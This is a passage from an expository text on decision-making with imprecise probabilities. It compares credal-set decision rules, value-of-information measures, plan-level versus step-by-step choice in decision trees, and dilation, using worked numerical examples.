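At 60% accuracy the multiplier is only 1.5. A result for state 1 moves the range to 0.333–0.818, which still includes 0.5, so f and g remain E-admissible. The range also includes probabilities below 0.4, where h is better than f, and above 0.6, where h is better than g, so h remains maximal. Interval dominance excludes nothing. Gamma-maximin still selects h, because f's lowest value has risen only to 0.333. A result for state 2 moves the range to 0.182–0.667, with the roles of f and g reversed, and every rule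 again permits the same options as before.

A test with an accuracy of 70% has an effect under three of the rules:

| Accuracy | Range after a result for state 1 | E-admissibility | Maximality | Interval dominance | Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.25 to 0.75 | f, g | f, g, h | f, g, h | h |
| 60% | 0.333 to 0.818 | f, g | f, g, h | f, g, h | h |
| 70% | 0.438 to 0.875 | f, g | f, g | f, g | f |
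| 80% | 0.571 to 0.923 | f | f | f | f |

The accuracy that each rule needs follows from the lowest starting probability. A result for state 1 makes g no longer E-admissible if it lifts even the most sceptical function above 0.5, which means odds above 1. That function starts with odds of 1/3, so the condition is

(1/3) × r/(1 − r) > 1, which gives r > 0.75.

At exactly 75% accuracy, the lowest probability becomes 0.5, where f and g tie, so g remains permissible. More generally, if the range starts at l, a single result for state 1 can exclude g only if the test's accuracy exceeds 1 − l. If the range starts at 0.1, for example, the test has to be more than 90% accurate.

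The other rules have a lower threshold for h. Maximality and interval dominance exclude h once f is worth more than 0.4 under every function, which requires odds above 2/3 and therefore an accuracy above two thirds. Gamma-maximin switches from h to f at the same point. Whether a test narrows the options therefore depends on the rule as well as the test. At 70% accuracy, for example, maximality excludes h but E-admissibility does not.

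A result that excludes no option can still contribute to a later exclusion. Suppose the agent runs the 60% test three times, the runs are independent given the state, and all three results favour state 1. Each result multiplies the odds of state 1 by 1.5. After two results the lowest probability of state 1 is 0.429, which excludes h under maximality but leaves f and g both E-admissible. After the third it is 0.529, and only f remains. The third result would not have removed g without the first two.

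### When the range does not close

Repeated observations do not always narrow the range of probabilities. Suppose state 1 is heads on the next toss, and each function in the credal set treats the tosses as independent with a fixed bias. A function that sets the bias at 0.3 still assigns heads a probability of 0.3 after any number of heads, so conditioning leaves the range unchanged.

Baltag and colleagues let such an agent learn by also ranking the biases by plausibility. Each observation multiplies a bias's plausibility by the observation's probability under that bias. The agent believes whatever holds under the most plausible biases. They prove that, with probability one, the agent's belief converges to the true probability, provided that the true probability was in the set and had a plausibility above zero. If the set is finite, the agent settles on the true probability after finitely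 many tosses.

Acting on the most plausible bias would narrow the options quickly, perhaps too quickly. One ranking that Baltag and colleagues consider uses Shannon entropy, a measure of how uninformative a distribution is, so a fair coin starts as the most plausible. After a single head, the most plausible bias is already about 0.70, and f is the best option by a wide margin. But one toss is very weak evidence, and the agent has not ruled out any bias between 0.25 and 0.75. Under E-admissibility with the whole set, both f and g would still be permissible.

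Conditioning can also narrow the range if the functions themselves learn from tosses. Seamus Bradley describes a family of such functions with two numbers. One is the initial probability of heads, m, and the other, s, governs how quickly the function learns. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(k + s·m)/(n + s).

The number s works like a count of imaginary earlier tosses. If s is 10 for every function and m runs from 0.25 to 0.75, ten tosses halve the width of the range. With seven heads, the range is 0.475 to 0.725, and g is still E-admissible. With eight heads, the range is 0.525 to 0.775, and only f is permissible.

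If the set instead contains functions with every positive value of s, no finite run of heads can exclude g, because some function with a large enough s will still recommend it. Philosophers call this belief inertia. For example, after 24 heads in a row, a function with m = 0.25 and s = 10,000 still gives heads a probability of about 0.252, and functions with larger values of s stay even closer to 0.25.

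One remedy is to leave out the stubborn functions. If s can be at most 10, the lowest probability of heads after 24 heads in a row is about 0.78. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of credal sets. That helps an agent whose evidence justifies a limit on s. An agent that knows nothing about the coin would have to justify a limit of 10 rather than 10,000, and the limit determines how many heads it takes to exclude g.

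Another remedy is to change the updating rule. *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* proposes a small modification that allows inductive learning but satisfies only a weaker form of coherence. To see what a modification might gain and lose, suppose the agent first discards every function that gave the result less than 95% of the highest probability any function gave it, and then conditions the rest.

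The 60% test excluded no options under ordinary conditioning, but it does when the agent first discards some probability functions. The function with p = 0.75 assigned the highest probability, 0.55, to a result for state 1. After that result, the agent discards every function that assigned it less than 0.5225, which means those with p below 0.6125. Conditioning the remaining functions gives a range of 0.703 to 0.818, so only f is permissible. By the same reasoning, only g is permissible after a result for state 2.

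This narrowing leads to a sure loss. Before the test, every function assigns probability 0.6 to the test being right, so the agent is glad to sell a bet that pays 1 if the test is right for 0.65. After either result, every remaining function assigns at least 0.703 to the test being right, so the agent is glad to buy the same bet back for 0.70. It has lost 0.05 whatever the result and the state. The modified rule removed an option by treating the test as more reliable than the agent knew it to be.

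Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, warn that competing rules for updating sets of probabilities often lead to incompatible inferences. They list sure loss and dilation among the possible effects. In dilation, a probability becomes less precise whichever result the agent learns. A claim that evidence has removed an option is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the updating rule. The calculations that follow condition each probability function in the set on the evidence separately.

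### Evidence that changes the choice without narrowing it

Evidence can be valuable even when only one option is permissible to begin with. Suppose the agent's probability range for state 1 is only 0.6 to 0.7. Option f is worth at least 0.6, g at most 0.4 and h exactly 0.4, so f is the only permissible option under every rule. The agent then observes the result of the 80% test.

A result for state 1 raises the range to 0.857–0.903, and f remains the only permissible option. A result for state 2 lowers the range to 0.273–0.368. Option g is then worth at least 0.632 and f at most 0.368, so g is the only permissible option under every rule. The test can therefore change which option is permissible, even though there is only one both before and after it.

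If this agent follows the test result, it gets a payoff of 1 whenever the test is right, which has a probability of 0.8 under every function in the set. Without the test, it would take f, which is worth between 0.6 and 0.7. The test therefore has a positive value under every function, from 0.1 to 0.2. The ordinary theory explains this, since evidence has value when it could change the choice. With a credal set, evidence can change the choice by replacing the only permissible option with another, as well as by removing one of several.

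### Measuring how much evidence narrows the options

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) defines a value of information for rules that score each option, such as Gamma-maximin. E-admissibility and maximality instead return a set of options. Iskandar says that an analyst who uses them needs a further convention for selecting an option or reporting the result to get a single number, but leaves that convention open. Several simple conventions are possible, and the three-option example shows their faults.

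The most obvious measure is the number of options the evidence removes. Either result of the 80% test removes one option under E-admissibility and two under maximality or interval dominance. Under Gamma-maximin it removes none, although the choice changes from h to f or g. The number is negative when the evidence adds options. For example, if the agent with the range 0.6–0.7 uses a 65% test, a result for state 2 moves the range to 0.447–0.557, and g becomes E-admissible alongside f.

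Duplicate options cause a more basic problem for counting. If we add an option f′ with the same payoff as f in every state, the agent starts with three E-admissible options: f, f′ and g. A result for state 1 from the 80% test removes one of them, and a result for state 2 removes two. The evidence now seems to do more after a result for state 2 than after a result for state 1, even though f′ gives the agent nothing new to choose.

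A second possible measure is the chance that only one permissible option will remain. If E-admissibility, maximality or interval dominance leaves only one option from a finite list, that option is best under every function in the set. A single remaining option means much less under Gamma-maximin, which permitted only h before the test even though h was not best under any function.

The 80% test leaves a single E-admissible option with probability 1, and the 60% test does so with probability 0. Duplicate options distort this measure too. If f′, a copy of f, is on the list, the 80% test leaves one option only when its result favors state 2. The probability of that result is 0.65 under the function that starts at 0.25 and 0.35 under the one that starts at 0.75. Adding the copy therefore changes the probability of leaving one option from 1 to a range from 0.35 to 0.65. The measure also assigns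 no value to reducing ten options to two, which could spare the agent a great deal of further inquiry.

The agent could merge exact duplicates before counting, but near-duplicates would remain. Suppose f* has utility 0.99 in state 1 and 0.02 in state 2. After the 80% test indicates state 1, f* is best when p is between 0.571 and 0.667, and f is best when p is between 0.667 and 0.923. Both remain permissible, although their expected utilities never differ by more than 0.008 in this range. The agent has no serious choice left to make, but counting options treats it like an agent still undecided between f and g.

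A third measure, based on regret, handles this better. For each function in the credal set, an option's regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best option's. Its worst regret is the largest such shortfall over the set. The measure is the greatest worst regret among the permissible options, which is the size of the largest mistake the agent could make while still choosing permissibly. Adding a duplicate option doesn't change this number, and in the case just described f* raises it only from 0 to about 0.008.

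But the third measure, the worst regret, can rise when the agent learns something. Before the test it is 0.5, because at p = 0.75 f is worth 0.75 and g is worth 0.25. If the 60% test indicates state 1, the highest probability of state 1 becomes 0.818, where f is worth 0.818 and g is worth 0.182. Option g is still E-admissible, so the worst regret rises to 0.636. A result for state 2 raises it to the same value, but f is then the option with the worst regret.

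The measure continues to rise with accuracy until g is no longer permissible. At 75%, g ties with f under the most sceptical function, and the worst regret is 0.8. Just above 75%, g is ruled out and the worst regret falls to zero. It would be odd to conclude that a 70% test leaves the agent worse off than a 60% test. The measure is higher at 70% because g has become a worse choice under most of the functions in the set, and the agent is still allowed to take it.

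One could instead look at the permissible option with the smallest worst regret. After the 60% test's result for state 1, that option is f. It does worst at p = 0.333, where it falls short of g by 0.333. This version falls steadily as the test becomes more accurate:

| E-admissible options | Before the test | After 60% result for state 1 | After 70% result for state 1 | After 80% result for state 1 |
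|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Greatest worst regret | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Smallest worst regret | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Maximal extent of f | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Maximal extent of g | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0 |

The smallest worst regret is informative only if the agent would choose the option that has it. An agent who chooses this way follows minimax regret, an established rule that Iskandar lists among those that score each option, but applies it only to options that are already E-admissible. Levi's security test would not single out the same option, because f and g tie with a worst payoff of 0. An agent who uses Levi's test may still take g after a 70% result for state 1.

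The last two rows use an option's maximal extent, which is the greatest distance between two probability functions under which that option is best. Jansen and colleagues proposed this measure for a fixed credal set, and comparing it before and after a test is a natural extension. The 60% test changes the extents but not the number of permissible options. f and g start with equal extents, and after a result for state 1 the extent of f is almost twice that of g. Adding f′, an exact duplicate of f, does not change these numbers, since f′ is best wherever f is.

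Adding the near-duplicate f* does alter the extents. With f* on the list after the 60% result for state 1, f is best only from 0.667 to 0.818, and its extent falls from 0.32 to 0.15, below g's 0.16. The evidence and the payoffs of f and g are unchanged, but f now ranks below g because f* is now best in part of the region where f was best.

Of these measures, only the extents come from the literature on E-admissibility. Minimax regret comes from decision theory more generally. The count, the chance that only one option remains permissible, and the greatest worst regret are examples of what an agent might try.

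The count, the chance and both regret measures also fail to register the test's value for the agent that started with the range 0.6–0.7. This agent has one permissible option before the 80% test and one after it, and the worst regret of the permissible option is zero both times. To register the switch from f to g, the agent has to evaluate f, the option it would otherwise have taken, after the result. After a result for state 2, f falls short of g by between 0.263 and 0.455. Multiplying this shortfall by the probability of the result, separately under each probability function, gives the test's value of 0.1 to 0.2.

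The question has no single answer for an agent that starts with the range 0.25–0.75, because the agent might have taken either f or g. If it would have taken f, a result for state 2 from the 80% test shows that f is worse than g under every function, by at least 0.143. If it would have taken g, a result for state 1 shows that g is worse than f by at least the same amount. So whichever option it would have picked, one of the two results would make it change its mind. Neither result of the 60% test would require that, since f and g both remain E-admissible.

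## Choosing a whole plan or choosing step by step in a decision tree

An agent who runs the 60% test can choose among f, g and h after seeing the result, or decide beforehand what to do after each result. If the agent has a credal set, these two methods can permit different choices.

### Decision trees and backward induction

A decision tree is a diagram of choices and events in the order they happen. At a choice node the agent picks a branch, and at a chance node an event outside the agent's control determines the branch. Each path through the tree ends in a payoff.

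Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, use the example of a woman who is going for a walk in the Lake District tomorrow. She first decides whether to buy a newspaper, at price c, for its weather forecast. If she buys it, a chance node follows with two branches, a forecast of rain and a forecast of dry weather. Either way, she then decides whether to take a waterproof, and finally it rains or stays dry.

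| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the waterproof | 10 | 15 |
| Leave it | 5 | 20 |

If she buys the newspaper, its price comes off every payoff.

A plan specifies which option to take at each choice node the agent could reach. The walker has six plans. Two skip the newspaper, and the other four buy it and specify whether to take the waterproof after each forecast. Plan-level choice, also called the normal form, applies the decision rule once, to all six plans. Step-by-step choice, also called the extensive form, applies the rule again at each choice node, using the agent's beliefs at that node.

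Suppose the walker has a single probability function, on which the probability of a rain forecast is 0.6 and the probability of rain is 0.7 after that forecast and 0.2 after a dry one. Backward induction solves the tree by starting from the last choices. After a forecast of rain, taking the waterproof is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 11.5 and leaving it is worth 9.5, so she would take it. After a dry forecast, leaving it is worth 17 and taking it is worth 14, so she would leave it. She can then replace those two choices with their values, which makes the newspaper worth 0.6 × 11.5 + 0.4 × 17 = 13.7, minus its price. Without the newspaper, both options are worth 12.5, so she should buy it if it costs less than 1.2.

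Comparing all six plans directly gives the same answer. Once the walker has the newspaper, a plan's expected utility is a sum with one term for each forecast, and each term depends only on what the plan does after that forecast. She maximizes the sum by maximizing each term, which is also what she does when she chooses step by step. The only exception is a forecast with probability zero. Its term is zero whatever the plan says, so comparing whole plans would allow a foolish option after that forecast.

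### Nine plans for the 60% test

The agent has three options after each of the 60% test's two results, so there are nine possible plans. The table gives each plan's expected utility when state 1 has probability p, and its range as p runs from 0.25 to 0.75. Under the plan in the third row, for example, the agent gets 1 if state 1 is actual and the test is right, which has probability 0.6p. The agent gets 0.4 if the result points to state 2, which has probability 0.6 − 0.2p. The plan's expected utility is therefore 0.6p + 0.4(0.6 − 0.2p) = 0.24 + 0.52p.

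| After a result for state 1 | After a result for state 2 | Expected utility | Range | Rules that permit the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | f | p | 0.25 to 0.75 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| f | g | 0.6 | 0.6 | all four |
| f | h | 0.24 + 0.52p | 0.37 to 0.63 | interval dominance, maximality |
| g | f | 0.4 | 0.4 | none |
| g | g | 1 − p | 0.25 to 0.75 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
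| g | h | 0.64 − 0.48p | 0.28 to 0.52 | none |
| h | f | 0.16 + 0.48p | 0.28 to 0.52 | none |
| h | g | 0.76 − 0.52p | 0.37 to 0.63 | interval dominance, maximality |
| h | h | 0.4 | 0.4 | none |

The plan in the second row is to follow the result. It yields 1 exactly when the test is right, so it is worth 0.6 under every function in the credal set. Maximality excludes four other plans because they are never worth more than 0.52, which leaves five. Three of these are E-admissible, because following the result is best when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, taking f regardless is best above that range, and taking g regardless is best below it.

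An agent who chooses step by step has more freedom than one who chooses a whole plan. After either result of this test, each rule permits the same options as before. Maximality and interval dominance permit f, g and h at both nodes, which allows all nine plans. E-admissibility permits f and g at both nodes, which allows four plans.

The extra plan under E-admissibility acts against the result, taking g when the test points to state 1 and f when it points to state 2. It succeeds only when the test is wrong, so it is worth 0.4 under every function, which is 0.2 less than following the result. Taking g after a result for state 1 is best if p was at most 0.4 before the test, and taking f after a result for state 2 is best if p was at least 0.6, so no single function makes both choices best. In the committee picture, the agent would take one expert's advice after one result and a different expert's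 advice after the other.

Gamma-maximin permits a single plan when the agent chooses step by step and a different one when the agent chooses a whole plan. Step by step, it selects h after both results, which guarantees 0.4. At plan level, it selects following the result, which guarantees 0.6. The plans differ because the worst-case function depends on the result. After a result for state 1, f does worst under the function that started at p = 0.25, and after a result for state 2, g does worst under the function that started at p = 0.75. An agent who chooses step by step guards against both functions, though they cannot both be right, while an agent who evaluates a whole plan has to use one function for both results.

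No list of permitted options at each node can pick out exactly the three E-admissible plans. After each result, some of these plans choose f and others choose g, so any such list would also permit the plan that acts against the result. Huntley and Troffaes (2011) make the same point about a tree of this shape in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*.

When an agent chooses a whole plan, whether an option is permissible can also depend on a branch the agent has already passed. Suppose the agent can take f⁺, the version of f that pays 1.01 in state 1, or give it up and then choose between f and g. If we consider only the second choice, f and g are both permissible. But f⁺ is better than f under every function, so only f⁺ and g are permissible in the whole tree, and an agent who has given up f⁺ should take g.

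Huntley and Troffaes call a solution "subtree perfect" if what it permits in any part of the tree does not depend on the rest of the tree, adapting an idea that Reinhard Selten introduced for games. They prove that plan-level choice has this property in every tree only if the decision rule ranks all options from best to worst, with ties allowed. The rule must also treat options alike if they give the same outcome in every remaining state, and it must satisfy a form of independence. If the rule meets these conditions, there is always a step-by-step solution that allows exactly the same plans. Peter Hammond had reached very similar conditions in 1988 by starting from step-by-step choice.

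None of the four rules for credal sets meets all these conditions. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance do not rank all options, and Gamma-maximin does but violates independence. This could be a reason to reject all four, and Huntley and Troffaes say one should think carefully before abandoning subtree perfectness. But the case of f⁺ counts against requiring subtree perfectness, since an agent who ignores what it has given up may end up with f.

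### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

If an agent's later choices may depart from its present plan, it has to decide how far to rely on that plan. Bradley and Steele illustrate the problem with Odysseus, who must sail past the sirens. He would most like to hear their song untied and stay on board, but he knows that the song will make him jump into the sea and drown. A naive chooser starts the plan that looks best now without considering whether it will follow it through, so a naive Odysseus would stay untied. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and treats them as fixed, as Odysseus does when he has his crew tie him to the mast.

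The philosopher Edward McClennen also described the resolute chooser, who adopts the best plan and keeps to it even when they would choose differently if deciding afresh. Odysseus can't be resolute, because the Sirens' song takes away his control. An agent with a credal set doesn't have this problem, since only its own decision rule would lead it away from the plan.

Suppose an agent who uses Gamma-maximin can run the 60% test before choosing. If it is naive, it runs the test intending to follow the result, but then picks h whichever result comes up and gets 0.4. If it is sophisticated, it foresees this and values the test at 0.4, the same as choosing h now, so it would not pay anything for the test. If it is resolute, it follows the result and expects 0.6. This requires choosing f after a result favoring state 1, even though f may then be worth as little as 0.333 and h guarantees 0.4. Philosophers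 disagree about whether it is rational to keep to the plan at that point.

An agent can avoid the problem if it does not have to make the later choice itself. Huntley and Troffaes note that normally only a person's own resolve keeps her to a plan. They suggest that choosing a whole plan may be acceptable only when she cannot change her mind, for example because she has instructed others in advance to carry it out.

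Sophisticated choice is harder to define when several options may be permissible later, because the agent cannot predict which one it will take. Bradley and Steele propose that, for each function in the credal set, the agent collect every expected utility its later choices could produce. Under E-admissibility, for example, the 60% test leads to one of four plans. At p = 0.5, these are worth 0.6 if the agent follows the result, 0.5 if it takes the same option either way, and 0.4 if it acts against the result. Without the test, f and g are both worth 0.5. Bradley and Steele say a present option beats another only if, under every function, its lowest value is above the other's highest. Neither testing nor skipping the test meets that condition here.

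The committee picture helps explain this verdict. An expert who puts p at 0.5 would want the test if he could decide what happens afterwards. But the committee decides, and E-admissibility lets it act on a different expert's advice after each result.

Huntley and Troffaes describe a different proposal by Teddy Seidenfeld. The agent works backwards, and if a choice node has several permissible options, the agent treats it as a chance node whose outcome is completely unknown. This requires a decision rule that can handle complete ignorance.

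### Carrying sets of plans back through the tree

An agent with a single probability function can replace each later choice with a number, but with a credal set, no single number summarizes everything the agent needs to know about that choice. Huntley and Troffaes therefore carry back a set of plans. At each of the last choice nodes, the agent applies its decision rule with the beliefs it would have there and discards the options the rule excludes. It then moves back one node, combines the surviving partial plans in every possible way, and applies the rule to the combinations, repeating this until it reaches the start of the tree. Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos had published a method of this kind in 2005, but it applied the rule only at choice nodes, whereas Huntley and Troffaes also apply it at chance nodes.

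For the 60% test under E-admissibility, f and g are both permissible after each result. Combining them gives four plans, and applying the rule to these removes the one that acts against the result. The remaining three are exactly the plans that plan-level choice permits. Although the method works backwards, it is not a form of step-by-step choice, because the agent still compares whole plans at the end.

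Maximality excludes no option after either result of the 60% test, so the agent still has to compare all nine plans. With the 70% test, maximality excludes h after either result, which leaves only four plans for the last comparison.

The method fails under Gamma-maximin. Only h remains after each result, so the agent discards the plan worth 0.6 before comparing whole plans. Huntley and Troffaes call this a particularly serious failure because the one plan left is worse than another that was available.

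They prove that their method finds the plan-level solution in every tree if and only if the decision rule meets four conditions:

1. If two options pay the same in every state that the evidence leaves open, the rule permits both or neither. This needs to hold only when one of them can form part of a permissible plan in a larger tree.
2. Removing excluded options from a list does not change which of the others are permissible.
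3. An option that the rule excludes from a list stays excluded when the list gets longer.
4. Suppose the rule excludes an option once the agent has learned that A occurred. Then, among plans that differ only in what they do if A occurs, the rule also excludes the plan that takes this option.

The second and third conditions together amount to path independence. An agent with a path-independent rule can split a list of options into parts, choose from each part, then choose among the options that remain, and get the same result as choosing from the whole list at once. All four rules meet the first three conditions, but only maximality and E-admissibility meet the fourth.

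Suppose that after A, one option beats another under every function. If two plans differ only in which of these options they choose after A, the difference in their value before A is known is that margin multiplied by the probability of A, which is above zero under every function. Maximality therefore rules out the plan with the worse option. For E-admissibility, if a plan is best under some function P, its choice after A must be best under P conditioned on A, since otherwise changing that choice would improve the plan. So an option that no function recommends after A cannot belong to an E-admissible plan.

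Both arguments require every function to give A a positive probability. Huntley and Troffaes assume this, and also that the credal set is convex and includes its boundary. If a function gives A zero probability, the fourth condition can fail, even for an agent with a single probability function.

Gamma-maximin fails the fourth condition in the 60% test. After a result for state 1, it excludes f in favour of h. But if the agent will take g after a result for state 2, the plan with f guarantees 0.6 and the plan with h only 0.37, so Gamma-maximin ranks the plan with f higher.

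Interval dominance fails it for a different reason. In an example from Huntley and Troffaes, if a fair coin lands heads, the agent chooses between 1 for certain and a bet worth between 2 and 3. Interval dominance excludes the 1. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets another bet, worth between 1 and 3. Before the toss, the plan that takes the 1 after heads is worth between 1 and 2, and the plan that takes the bet is worth between 1.5 and 3. These ranges overlap because both plans include the tails bet, which widens them. Interval dominance therefore permits both plans, even though the second is better by at least 0.5 under every function.

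### The newspaper tree with a credal set

Huntley and Troffaes then give the walker a credal set. Each function in it mixes the original function, with weight 0.9, and an arbitrary distribution, with weight 0.1. Across the set, the probability of rain runs from 0.45 to 0.55 without the newspaper, from about 0.59 to 0.75 after a forecast of rain, and from about 0.16 to 0.37 after a dry forecast.

The waterproof gains her 5 if it rains and loses her 5 if it stays dry, so it is worth taking when rain is more likely than not. Under maximality, she should take it after a forecast of rain and leave it after a dry one. Without the newspaper, both options are permissible. Three of her six plans are left: buy the newspaper and follow its forecast, skip it and take the waterproof, or skip it and leave the waterproof.

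Consider the first two of these. Apart from the price, they differ only when the forecast is dry. Following the forecast then gains 5 if the day is dry and loses 5 if it rains. Under the original function a correct dry forecast has a probability of 0.32 and a wrong one 0.08, so the expected gain is 5 × (0.32 − 0.08) = 1.2. The arbitrary part of each mixture can contribute anything from −5 to 5. Over the credal set the gain therefore runs from

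0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.58 to 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.58.

Comparing the newspaper with leaving the waterproof behind gives the same range, because the case of a wet forecast mirrors this one. The permissible plans therefore depend on the price as follows:

| Price of the newspaper | Permissible plans under maximality |
|---|---|
| Below 0.58 | buy it and follow it |
| 0.58 to 1.58 | all three |
| Above 1.58 | skip it, and either take or leave the waterproof |

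With one probability function, the cut-off price was 1.2, but with the credal set, buying and not buying are both permissible over a range of prices. Whatever the price, the walker follows the newspaper if she buys it.

Gamma-maximin is also consistent in this tree. Whether the walker chooses step by step or chooses a whole plan, the best option under the rule is to buy the newspaper and follow it if the price is below 0.58. The two ways of choosing can agree in a particular tree even when the rule fails the fourth condition.

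### Interval dominance as a first filter

Troffaes suggested interval dominance as a quick first filter for a single choice, and his work with Huntley extends the idea to trees. If a quick rule never excludes an option that a stricter rule permits, and the stricter rule meets the four conditions, the agent can use the quick rule at every node and then apply the stricter rule once, to the remaining plans. Huntley and Troffaes prove that this gives the exact plan-level solution for the stricter rule. The agent can therefore use interval dominance as a filter before maximality or E-admissibility, and maximality as a filter before E-admissibility.

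In the newspaper tree, before subtracting the newspaper's price, taking the waterproof after a forecast of rain is worth at least 11.27, and leaving it is worth at most 11.14. After a dry forecast, leaving it is worth at least 14.39, and taking it is worth at most 14.22. Interval dominance therefore removes the same three plans that maximality removed. If the newspaper costs 0.5, applying maximality to the remaining three plans leaves only the plan of buying it and following its forecast.

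Interval dominance rules out much less if the walker applies it once to all six plans. When the newspaper costs 0.5, the best guarantee that any plan offers is 12.33. One plan is to buy the newspaper but leave the waterproof behind regardless of the forecast. Interval dominance permits this plan because it is worth between 11.25 and 12.75, and 12.75 exceeds 12.33, even though the walker would be paying for a forecast and ignoring it. Working backwards removes the plan, because interval dominance rules out leaving the waterproof behind once the forecast is rain. Huntley and Troffaes report that the plans interval dominance permits by working backwards are always among those it permits when applied to whole plans.

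### Computing cost

The number of plans grows very quickly with the size of the tree. If every path passes through at least n choice nodes with at least two options each, there are at least 2ⁿ plans. Chance nodes add many more. For example, a single test with ten possible results and three options after each allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans, and a full check for maximality would need about 3.5 billion pairwise comparisons.

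Working backwards, the agent first makes six comparisons after each result, or 60 in all. If one option survives after each result, only one plan remains. If two survive after each, there are 1,024 plans and about a million comparisons. If all three survive, the agent must still compare all 59,049 plans. The method therefore helps least when the credal set is wide, and Huntley and Troffaes accept that an agent may then need an approximation. The agent must also store every surviving plan at every stage.

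Their larger example concerns an oil prospector, with payoffs in units of $10,000. Drilling costs 7 and brings in 0, 12 or 27, depending on how rich the site is. The prospector can first pay 1 for a test with three possible results, so there are ten plans, two without the test and eight with it. After the worst result, drilling is worth between −0.96 and 1.15, and maximality permits both drilling and giving up. Drilling is worth at least 4.75 after the second result and at least 10.07 after the third, so maximality permits only drilling in both cases. Without the test, drilling is worth at least 5.85.

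Three plans reach the final comparison. Drilling without a test beats testing and then drilling regardless by 1, the cost of the test. It also beats testing and then drilling unless the result is the worst one, by at least 0.79 under every function. Drilling without a test is therefore the only maximal plan, and hence the only E-admissible one, even though the probabilities are imprecise. The prospector never has to compare more than three plans at once. Kikuti and his co-authors had found a different solution to the same problem. Huntley and Troffaes corrected some inconsistent probability intervals in that earlier version, but they could not explain why the solutions differ because the earlier paper does not give its calculations in detail.

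For Gamma-maximin, Iskandar defines the value of information over whole plans. A plan's expected utility is a weighted sum of payoffs, so if the credal set consists of all mixtures of a few probability functions, the plan's lowest expected utility occurs at one of those functions. In the 60% test, for example, the agent only has to check each plan at p = 0.25 and p = 0.75. Searching over all the plans is harder than scoring one, because the number of plans is finite only if the test has finitely many results. For tests with continuous results, Iskandar suggests limiting the search to plans with a particular structure, or using dynamic programming, a rule fitted by regression, or another controlled approximation.

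An agent with perfect information will learn the state itself, so it doesn't need to search among plans. Taking the best option in each state is the best plan under every function. For other evidence, Iskandar warns that searching only among the plans that are best under some function can miss the Gamma-maximin plan. This happens in the three-option example without a test, where only f and g are ever best but Gamma-maximin picks h.

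## Free evidence that leaves more options permissible

Conditioning can add an option to the permissible set as well as remove one. For the agent whose range was 0.6 to 0.7, only one of the 65% test's two results added an option. In other cases, the agent knows before looking that every possible result will leave more options permissible. An agent who follows Gamma-maximin may then pay not to look.

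### What dilation is

These cases depend on dilation, in which a probability becomes less precise whichever result the agent learns. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of it in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993). Write low(E) and high(E) for the lowest and highest probability of an event E over the credal set, and low(E | H) and high(E | H) for the same two numbers after conditioning on H. An observation dilates E when, for every possible result H,

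low(E | H) < low(E) ≤ high(E) < high(E | H).

Every result has to lower the bottom of the range and raise the top. Seidenfeld and Wasserman call this strict dilation because the two outer inequalities are strict.

Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, take an example from Seidenfeld. The agent knows very little about an event G, and gives it every probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone also tosses a fair coin that has nothing to do with G. There is a match if G occurs and the coin lands heads, or if G does not occur and the coin lands tails. Under a function that gives G probability q, the probability of a match is

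0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5,

whatever q is. Now the agent learns how the coin landed. If it landed heads, there is a match only if G occurs, so the probability of a match becomes q. If it landed tails, the probability becomes 1 − q. Either way, a probability of exactly 0.5 has turned into a range from 0.1 to 0.9.

Pedersen and Wheeler also prove when dilation occurs. They measure how far two events are from being independent by the ratio

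p(E and H) / (p(E) × p(H)).

The ratio is 1 if the events are independent under p, above 1 if they are positively correlated, and below 1 if they are negatively correlated. An observation dilates E exactly when two conditions hold for each result H. E and H must be negatively correlated under every function that puts the probability of E given H close to its lowest value, and positively correlated under every function that puts it close to its highest. For a match and heads, the ratio is 2q, which is below 1 when q is under 0.5 and above 1 when q is over 0.5, so both conditions hold. They also hold for tails, with the two ranges of q swapped.

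An observation therefore cannot dilate an event if the two are independent under every function in the set, because conditioning then leaves the event's probability unchanged. It also cannot dilate the event if the event is correlated with a given result in the same direction under every function. For example, a result for state 1 from the 60% test raises the probability of state 1 under every function, so it cannot lower the bottom of the range.

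### Whether the updating rule is at fault

Many philosophers see dilation as a sign that something has gone wrong, though they disagree about what. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* describes one group of critics who think it refutes imprecise probabilities. On the traditional view, new information should either reduce an agent's ignorance or, if it is irrelevant, leave it unchanged. When a match dilates, heads and tails have the same effect on the range, so it seems not to matter which one the agent learns, yet the agent ends up less certain.

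Pedersen and Wheeler report that Roger White, one of these critics, held in 2010 that an agent can avoid the trouble by keeping objective and subjective probabilities apart and following Laplace's principle of indifference. The principle gives possibilities equal probabilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them over another. It would presumably give G a probability of 0.5, and the probability of a match would then stay at 0.5 after heads or tails. But the agent would be treating an event it knows almost nothing about like the toss of a fair coin, which credal sets were introduced to avoid.

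A second group accepts imprecise probabilities and gives up the idea that an agent should always update on what it learns. Henry Kyburg's theory always selects the most precise estimate available, which rules out dilation but conflicts with conditioning. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even information relevant to its prediction. In the example, an agent who ignored the coin would keep giving a match a probability of 0.5.

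That seems wrong as a matter of belief. Once the agent knows that the coin landed heads, it knows that there is a match if and only if G occurs. If it keeps a probability of 0.5 for a match and a range of 0.1 to 0.9 for G, it gives different probabilities to two claims that it knows are either both true or both false. Ignoring the coin might still be a good betting policy.

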